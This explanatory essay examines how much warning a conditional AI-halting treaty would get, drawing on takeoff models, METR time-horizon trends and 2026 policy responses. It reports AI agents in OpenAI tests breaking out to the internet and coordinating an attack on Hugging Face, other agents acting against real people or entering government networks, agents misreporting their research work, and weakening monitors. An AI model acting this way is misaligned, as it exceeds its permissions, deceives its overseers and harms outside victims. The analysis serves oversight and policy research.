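Adding researchers does not speed up progress much if they lack the chips to test their ideas. Testing a new training method means training models with it, which takes computing power. Automated researchers could produce vast numbers of ideas, but a fixed stock of chips limits how many they can test. Progress then depends on how far better thinking can reduce the need for experiments, for example through more careful design or by running only the most promising ones.

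Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, researchers can largely make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, the scarcity eventually limits what any number of researchers can achieve. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had combined staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, and got two different answers.

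- If the relevant input is raw computing power, the elasticity is 2.58, and an explosion driven by software alone is at least plausible.
- If the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of the latest models, the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra researchers would then add nothing unless they could run more experiments.

The answers differ because computing power became much cheaper over the decade, while frontier models grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. The data cannot show which answer is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

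Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small models already works, and that more research could improve it. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many, and progress jumps once. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this one-time jump does not change whether progress keeps accelerating. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and nobody has measured whether it does.

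### Tasks without checkable answers

AI improves fastest at tasks that a computer can score, because a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Much of research can't be scored automatically, including the choice of a question and the decision to abandon an approach that isn't working. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

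Their best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for running experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers spotted many of the problems that the original authors later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

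In two studies from October, AI agents fell short on research tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers on problems supplied by scientists at US national laboratories. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

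Patel replies that AI research needs less of this judgement than it seems to. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) starts from mathematics, where AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing that it can ask deep questions. That gap matters in mathematics because the aim is partly to understand. AI companies care mainly about whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they can measure that. Patel thinks much progress could come from persistence and from connecting existing ideas. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) lists measures that do not depend on any particular method, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters a new video game.

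One of those critics, Cindy Wu, objects that defining the measure is most of the work, because a vague aim has to be turned into something an AI can pursue without cheating. Patel answers that real improvements tend to show up on many measures at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was built for translation but also turned out to work for images.

Patel does not claim that AI can write good papers, so the failed papers do not refute Patel's argument. The result from Owen and Bye is harder to dismiss, because inventing a better training technique is the kind of measurable task on which Patel expects AI to do well, but it covers only one technique. Kirgis and colleagues also ran their main tests on Claude Opus 4.8 and plan to repeat them, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The gap may therefore last for years or close within a few model releases,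 and a warning time that depends on it is equally uncertain.

### Things that take time

Some steps in AI development are slow however clever the researcher is. Building chip factories takes years, which is why most fast-takeoff scenarios rely on software. A long training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every new generation needed such a run, a developer could produce at most four generations a year, and a treaty trigger set two generations before the point of no return would give at least six months of warning. But developers can also keep improving a model they have already trained, or find methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues do not know how much progress either approach allows.

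Physical limits can also work against defenders. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person. Legislatures are also slow, so the institutional friction that delays AI's effects would delay a halt too.

### The last tenth

These arguments share some arithmetic, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people do with AI: the part of a job that AI cannot speed up limits the speed-up of the whole. If AI does a share p of the work and does it s times as fast as people,

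speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days and AI can do 90 of them.

1. If AI works 10 times as fast as people, its part takes 9 days. With the 10 days that people still need, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3 times.
2. If AI works 100 times as fast, its part takes 0.9 days and the project takes 10.9, a speed-up of 9.2 times.
3. If AI's part takes no time at all, the project still takes 10 days. The speed-up is 10 times and can never be more.

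The limit of ten holds only if nothing can replace the slow tasks. Often something can, at least in part. A team short of expert judgement about which experiment to run might run fifty cheap ones instead. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the ceiling that allows for this. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, and all the human researchers move to the tasks that AI cannot do,

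ceiling on research output = (1 − p)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ at zero, this gives the tenfold limit again. Tadepalli sets σ to 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370-fold. The table shows both limits and the shortest time in which ten years of ordinary progress could happen under the tenfold limit, if progress keeps pace with research output.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling, no substitution | Ceiling, σ = 0.61 | Ten years of progress, no substitution |
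|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times | 5 years |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times | 12 months |
| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times | 5 weeks |

The enormous figures in the third column are upper limits for a company with unlimited AI labour, which no company has. Even in the strict version, 90% automation could fit a decade of progress into a year, though progress would not become explosive. Patel forecasts a smaller speed-up, with automated research compressing the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years, into one. That sixfold speed-up is possible even if a tenth of the work remains slow.

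Recent data allow a crude check of the strict formula. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. Under the formula, that share allows a speed-up of at most 1.35 times, below the 1.7 times that the AI Futures forecasters inferred from METR's findings. If both figures are roughly right, either the formula underestimates AI's contribution or AI is also speeding up much of the work that people still lead. The second explanation seems very likely.

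Economists have the same dispute about growth in general. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti find that slowly improving tasks hold back the whole economy even when AI automates much of the rest, while Davidson and co-authors find that explosive growth is still possible if automation spreads fast enough. In both cases, the outcome depends on how quickly the share of tasks not yet automated falls from a tenth to a hundredth.

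Tadepalli tries to measure this for AI research. In the model, acceleration can sustain itself with fixed chips and staff only if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough and also becomes more efficient, so that each chip supplies more and more AI labour on the tasks already automated. Neither can make up for the other, so the return on each must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for taking over tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration becomes self-sustaining in 49% of simulations. Efficiency is a tighter limit than the unautomated tasks in 80% of simulations, which weakens the case for expecting hard-to-automate tasks to provide the warning. However, the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, so a gradualist could fairly treat 49% as too high.

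### Smooth progress and long warning

People often treat gradual progress and long warning as the same thing, partly because of how the debate began. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who then expected a slow takeoff, defined it as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which output doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, close to the recent average, doubling takes about 23 years. A slow takeoff by this definition would therefore be hard to miss, because there would be several years of unprecedented growth before output first doubled in a single year.

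Growth can meet the definition of a slow takeoff without leaving time to act. Suppose output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, then in six months. Growth is smooth throughout, and the takeoff counts as slow. Suppose also that a halt stops being useful when the one-year doubling begins. A government that acts when the four-year doubling ends has two years to put a halt in place. If it waits until the two-year doubling ends, it has no time left.

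Output might also be the wrong thing to watch, because it measures what people buy and sell, and an AI system could escape from a company's computers before growth had changed at all. World output has not doubled in any recent four-year period, so if superintelligence came within a year (the one-in-three possibility that Christiano described to Patel) and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his own definition.

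Another disadvantage of smooth change for a treaty is that no single month stands out. Mowshowitz doesn't expect recursive self-improvement or the loss of people's ability to change course to happen at one identifiable moment, but still thinks there is a point of no return. If a measure of danger rises by the same percentage every month, the case for halting looks much the same in March as in April. The recognition delay could then use up most of a warning that lasts several years.

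Gradualists can fairly answer that smooth progress gives people more chances to learn from incidents with weak systems before stronger ones exist. Kapoor and colleagues want frequent open-ended tests so that early warnings of AI's effects reach people in time. In the debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo thinks these chances will pass quickly. Once AI research is fully automated, he expects remaining weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people, to "melt away relatively quickly".

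### From months to decades

Hardly anyone who holds the gradual view has stated a warning time, so most of the values below are inferences. The two rows for Erdil give the time from December 2026 to the event named, assuming that people keep control until then.

| Basis | Implied W | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation | about 13 years | inference from Erdil's date |
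| Erdil's 10–20% chance of a software explosion within three years | under 3 years, with a probability of 10–20% | inference from Erdil's probability |
| Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption in safety-critical fields | decades, for harms that need wide adoption | their figure for adoption; its use as W is an inference |
| Christiano's 2018 definition of slow takeoff | at least 4 years, from the start of the four-year doubling | inference from the definition |
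| 90% of research automated, no substitution, ten years of ordinary progress still to go | at least 12 months | illustration |
| Two more generations, each needing a three-month training run | at least 6 months | inference from Chan and colleagues' figure |

A later trigger would shorten the 13 years. If the trigger were AI automating most AI research, and that happened in 2036, Erdil's median would leave about four years. The four years in Christiano's row are hard to use in full, because nobody could be sure that output would double in four years until most of that time had passed.

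Forecasters who doubt that AI progress will speed up greatly still think it might. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked forecasting experts to suppose that AI had come to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. In that case, they estimated an 18% chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. That is close to Erdil's estimate, although this speed-up is only threefold. A government that accepted either estimate would plan for several years of warning but still face nearly a one-in-five chance of having much less.

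## How is a warning recognised, and how long does that take?

The recognition delay R depends largely on the treaty's trigger. The drafters could choose the computing power used to train a model, capability test results, the measured speed of AI research, or incidents in which AI systems break out of their limits.

### What each sign can detect

A training-compute threshold gives the earliest warning, because a developer has to reserve the chips before training starts. It also needs the least interpretation, but the size of a training run is only loosely related to danger. For example, most of the activity in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from an internal research model at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a much smaller part, so a compute threshold would not have distinguished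 between them.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date as software improves. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods cut this to a third every year. After two years it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, so a model that exceeds a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ today would then fall below it. According to METR, compute growth did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so a compute threshold would probably have shown nothing unusual there.

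Capability tests measure what a model can do once it is at least partly trained. They can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it, but only if the testers have access to the model and know how to get its best performance. They give officials less evidence about whether the model would use the ability, which is one of the conditions for loss of control.

Measuring the speed of AI research is the most direct way to detect the feedback loop behind a fast takeoff, but a rate has to be measured over a period. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed was based on about a year of data. Anthropic's own threshold partly avoids this delay because, according to Cotra, the company can meet it by either observing doubled progress or expecting it. An expectation can come months before a measurement, but outsiders can hardly check it.

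Incidents show a model's abilities and its behaviour together, so they leave less to argue about. But they are also the last kind of warning to arrive, and a serious enough first incident could itself be the loss of control. An incident cannot trigger a halt if nobody notices it, or if the company that notices it does not tell anyone.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known capability measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It describes how hard the task is, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on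 a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was around 7 months, according to METR (2026).

Taking one of these measurements is fairly quick. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers run the model six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in total. These should take a day, but with equipment failures, faulty tasks and human review for cheating, the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

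A government or company that disliked the result could dispute it for much longer. Over t months, with a doubling time of d months, the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

The table starts from 27 hours and assumes that the trend continues while people argue.

| Length of evaluation and dispute | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Horizon at the end | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Horizon at the end |
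|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.09 times | 30 hours | 1.05 times | 28 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours | 1.3 times | 36 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours | 1.8 times | 49 hours |

About as much growth now happens during three months of argument as happened in six months at the old rate. If a treaty set its trigger at 40 hours, a working week, the best models would pass it about two months after reaching 27 hours. A three-month evaluation begun when a model reached 27 hours could correctly conclude that this model had not met the trigger, even though a newer model had met it a month before the evaluation ended.

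### Tests that are harder to interpret

The measurements are also becoming less certain. In May 2026 METR warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable readings above 16 hours, because it contained too few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. When METR introduced that set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the other times. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most human times in the new set are estimates too.

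*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much these uncertain human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

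If estimates on the new tasks could also be off by a factor of 2.3, the true value behind METR's 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals 4.3 months of progress. The 40-hour trigger might therefore be more than six months away, or the best models might have passed it already. METR's trend is a good guide to how fast models are improving, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether a model has crossed a particular threshold, as a treaty trigger requires.

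Equal multiples of task length also need not be equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to complete it. Difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that flat stretch the relationship is close to regular, so recent doublings are probably more comparable with each other than with the early ones.

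Some abilities that matter for AI research don't fit on this scale. METR asked models to design evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff judged them. According to Faisal, none of the evaluations was good enough to use, but Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". An official could see from grades like these that the models had improved, but could not easily extrapolate to a date.

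### The Hugging Face incident

Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, and the incident provides measured delays for one real warning. OpenAI later called it a "warning shot". Its published timeline begins two months before the break-in, during the training of several research models.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since first message | Days since break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
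| An agent leaves the first unauthorised message | 12 May | 0 | |
| An agent first reaches the internet without permission | 26 May | 14 | |
| OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | 5 July | 54 | |
| Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 60 | 0 |
| Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | 16 July | 65 | 5 |
| OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert | 19 July | 68 | 8 |
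| OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 20 July | 69 | 9 |
| OpenAI discloses its involvement | 21 July | 70 | 10 |
| OpenAI first describes the agents' coordination in public | 5 August | 85 | 25 |
| OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 26 August | 106 | 46 |

Internal detection could be dated to late May or to 19 July. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. The people who handled the outage in July did not know how significant what the team had seen was, so they fixed what they took to be a security problem, and the tests resumed. The 19 July alert, which led OpenAI to the cause, came about seven weeks after the team's observation.

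The recognition delay, R, therefore depends on what the treaty counts as a trigger. If unauthorised internet access were enough, R would have started on 26 May and lasted 55 days for OpenAI and 92 days for a body that waited for the independent report. If the trigger were a break-in at another company, R would have been 9 and 46 days respectively. These figures cover only the time until the facts were available, and a treaty body would still have to decide whether the facts met the trigger.

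The reported facts also changed during the investigation. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's first notice reported access to limited internal data while the company was still assessing the effects, and a technical reconstruction followed on 27 July. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that investigators found about 700 attacking agents, when earlier there were believed to have been one or two. An official deciding in late July would have been judging what looked like a much smaller event.

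The outside investigation was short and depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They returned on 15 and 16 August for a fuller set of records because those they had seen were incomplete (METR, 2026). Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covers 26 June to 13 July, although Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes May, so the public account of what happened then comes from OpenAI.

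Better monitoring could have shortened some of these delays. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, instead of eight days after it. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. Even that alert would have come almost two months after the first message.

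The case was easier in one respect than those treaty officials should expect, because the victim, Hugging Face, was a separate company with its own reasons to investigate and go public. If agents took control of systems only inside the company that built them, there might be no outside victim to report it.

### Monitoring is getting harder

Monitors like OpenAI's work best when a model writes out its reasoning and the text reflects what the model is doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models before release, has been checking whether this is still the case. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. By December AISI had test results, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that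 many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out that oversight is needed both to stop agents before they do harm and to understand an incident afterwards. Weaker monitoring could therefore lengthen R by delaying the discovery of an incident and by making it harder to establish what happened. Also, if monitors miss more than they used to, officials who see no incidents have less reason to believe that there were none.

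Testing can stop altogether for a while. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most testing until around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). At the current doubling time, horizons grow by about a fifth in one month and by nearly half in two. An institute responsible for certifying a treaty trigger could lose a month or more in the same way, perhaps just after an incident had shown why its tests were needed.

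### Missed alarms and false alarms

Officials can recognise a warning sooner by accepting weaker evidence, but they will then order more unnecessary halts. Suppose that institutes assess 1,000 models over the life of a treaty and that 10 of them are truly dangerous. A strict standard might catch 6 of the dangerous models and wrongly flag about 10 of the safe ones, while a loose standard might catch 9 and wrongly flag 99.

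| Standard | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% |
| Loose | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| Loose, then a second test | 8 | 2 | 10 | 45% |

The loose standard catches three more dangerous models and causes 89 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing a dangerous model is at least 30 times as bad as an unnecessary halt. If a miss could mean permanently losing control of AI, many people would accept the extra false alarms. But when 11 out of 12 alarms are false, governments may stop obeying them, and the treaty would then fail to stop even the dangerous models that are correctly identified.

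In the last row, institutes repeat the loose test on every model it flags. They catch more dangerous models than under the strict standard, with no more false alarms, but the time the second test takes adds to R for every dangerous model. These results also depend on the two tests making their mistakes independently. Two tests that rely on the same tasks or the same monitor would tend to be wrong about the same models, so the real gain would be smaller.

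Testers already face a version of this choice. AISI repeatedly revised a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests to reduce false positives, then used known examples to estimate how much cheating the monitor missed. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Accepting some missed cases to avoid false positives is reasonable in research, where a false accusation spoils the data. A treaty body that adjusted its tests the same way would be choosing to miss some real warnings.

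Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has expected responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A treaty with a similar rule would cap R, because a dispute could no longer postpone the halt. The comparison is limited, since pausing one company's test for an afternoon is far less disruptive than halting frontier training in several countries.

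### Models that outsiders have not seen

METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. If a trigger depends on these published results, any time a company spends using a model internally before release is lost as warning time. Suppose a company used its best model for three months before releasing it, and progress inside the company followed the public trend. Its staff would be working with a model that had a 48-hour time horizon while the published figure was 27 hours. The three months would count towards R even if officials acted on the day of publication.

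A released model may not be measured either. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and at one point in 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time-horizon measurement. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that drove the Hugging Face attack, so tests of released models would never have covered it.

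Four companies let METR test their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). The public report came out on 19 May, seven weeks after the end of the period it covered. METR found that none of the models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented ones as of 19 May. This is partly reassuring about how far ahead the companies were, but any lead they had held in February had gone by the time the public could read about it. Companies could also have particular claims removed or leave the exercise without any public notice, and under a treaty, the company with the most alarming model would have the most reason to leave.

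### The same evidence, read in opposite ways

Even complete data might not produce agreement. The day after METR published its November results, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that charts like METR's greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

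At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a gap of that size equals 18 or 19 months of progress. Two institutes applying the same trigger, one using benchmarks and the other using real work, could therefore reach the same finding about a year and a half apart. The interval would be longer if Naam is right that horizons on real work are growing more slowly.

METR's description of its method already gives part of the reason for this gap. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and AI performs substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Naam also responds to critics who suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, or that some of the real tasks were impossible. For loss of control, though, the benchmark may be the more relevant measure. Breaking into a computer system has a clear result, and OpenAI's agents did it when, by Naam's figures, AI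 could reliably do only a few minutes of ordinary work at the company.

People who accept the same finding can still disagree about what it implies. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the acceleration at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep speeding up. The reasoning separates the feedback loop into steps:

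1. Better AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than before, because a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in labour.
2. More labour has to produce more research even if computing power for experiments does not grow. Progress has already doubled in speed without running into a shortage, which rules out the most pessimistic views of this step. A shortage could still appear later.
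3. More research has to produce better AI. Some of the recent speed-up may have come from progress becoming easier, which would make this step stronger too.

Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration therefore has to give more weight to the third step, so this doubt does not remove the warning. But a government that followed Davidson would conclude that AI research was close to being automated and would learn little about how quickly danger would follow. Its officials could fully accept METR's finding and still disagree with their counterparts abroad about whether it justified a halt.

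## How quickly have governments acted on AI warnings so far?

Governments have received warnings about AI for several years, which gives some evidence of how quickly they act. They usually issue statements first, then obtain voluntary commitments from companies, then pass binding laws. A law is enforceable only once its provisions have taken effect and an official can penalise violations. A company that wanted to continue a training run could ignore statements, voluntary commitments and laws that are not yet enforceable.

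### The autumn of 2026

The best-documented sequence of events followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The table counts from 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its involvement. Counting from the break-in would add ten days to each figure.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since disclosure | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 September | Company leaders call for a slowdown | 53–54 | statement |
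| 21 September | 22 countries declare that AI must stay under human control | 62 | statement |
| 23 September | Two members of Congress propose a ban on superintelligence | 64 | bill |
| 25–26 September | The US and China announce a channel for AI incidents | 66–67 | agreement between governments |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | 70 | voluntary commitment |
| 30 November | Britain proposes a "Manchester Compact" | 132 | statement |
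| 3 December | The six companies accept deadlines under the accord | 135 | voluntary commitment |

By 14 September, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) was already assessing the company leaders' commitments. Dario Amodei's plan, which he summarises in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. Anthropic has begun the first step, which it could take alone, but the other two need governments.

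The calls came seven weeks before the midterm elections, a bad time for legislation. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported on 16 September that the chance to pass a law before the elections was essentially gone. A legislature's speed therefore depends partly on when in its calendar a warning arrives, which a treaty cannot control.

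On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel cited the Hugging Face attack when it warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Finland and Norway led the 22-country declaration the same day. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

Five of the seven steps in the table fall within 18 days. Some of this clustering is coincidence rather than a quick collective reaction, because the General Assembly opens every September and governments arrange state visits well ahead. The incident probably affected the content of leaders' statements more than their timing.

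### Two bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the bill of 23 September. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The bill is the only step in the table that would legally stop frontier development, and unlike a conditional treaty, it would not wait for a trigger.

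Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and by early December it had not become law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that AI bills were still in committee and that Sanders was again urging colleagues to pause advanced AI. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats are due to take control, which may help, but Trump has resisted new AI rules and could veto the bill.

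Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass a narrower bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to a proposed AI Safety Board and the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz said he was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with two other senators.

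Warner's bill might have led to an earlier warning, though it would not have halted anything. It would have given developers 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if the incident put national security in imminent danger. The 72-hour rule would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role in the break-in a day after discovering it. The 30-day rule could have mattered more, because a team at OpenAI noticed the agents' forbidden internet access in late May. If that had counted as an incident, a report would have been due around 25 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

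### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI) carries the signatures of the president and of executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that each company should set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
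- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the others

Under the accord, companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. They must fix the problems that auditors find, but none of the four layers sets a point at which they must stop training. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

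The original text set no dates. A White House AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and on 3 December its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The board committees and the standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*), which also notes that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" the controls must monitor. Companies face no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

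A promise came 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and deadlines for keeping it came 65 days after that. If every company meets the first deadline, all six will have auditors 163 days after the disclosure, but the auditors will still need time to do the audits.

### Did anything binding follow?

AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the administration took a stricter measure on 9 October, when it began requiring AI companies to report and fix security incidents. This came after one of Anthropic's models had accessed government networks without authorisation. AiSeek compiled this account from two other sources, so it is less certain than the rest of the chronology. If it is right, a mandatory rule followed OpenAI's disclosure within 80 days. But the administration had not specified any penalties, and a company could fully comply while continuing to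 train models.

Officials have also used informal pressure. Before the September talks with China, the administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed licensing law as in effect formalising the administration's current approach, which implies that officials already have a say in which models companies release. Informal pressure is probably the fastest tool a government has, since it needs no new law. But officials have so far used it on models in use or awaiting release, and it works only if the company complies. A company might resist harder if officials told it to stop training altogether while its rivals carried on.

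By December members of Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. The strongest, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is delay, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If it had become law on the day they wrote, 4 December 2026, those measures would have started in June 2028. The AI Futures forecasters think AI that can fully automate AI research will more likely than not arrive during 2027.

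The draft's one important exception is that the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders. A conditional treaty needs a power like that in place before it is triggered, and the draft shows that legislators can separate it from the slower rules.

### The hotline and the Manchester Compact

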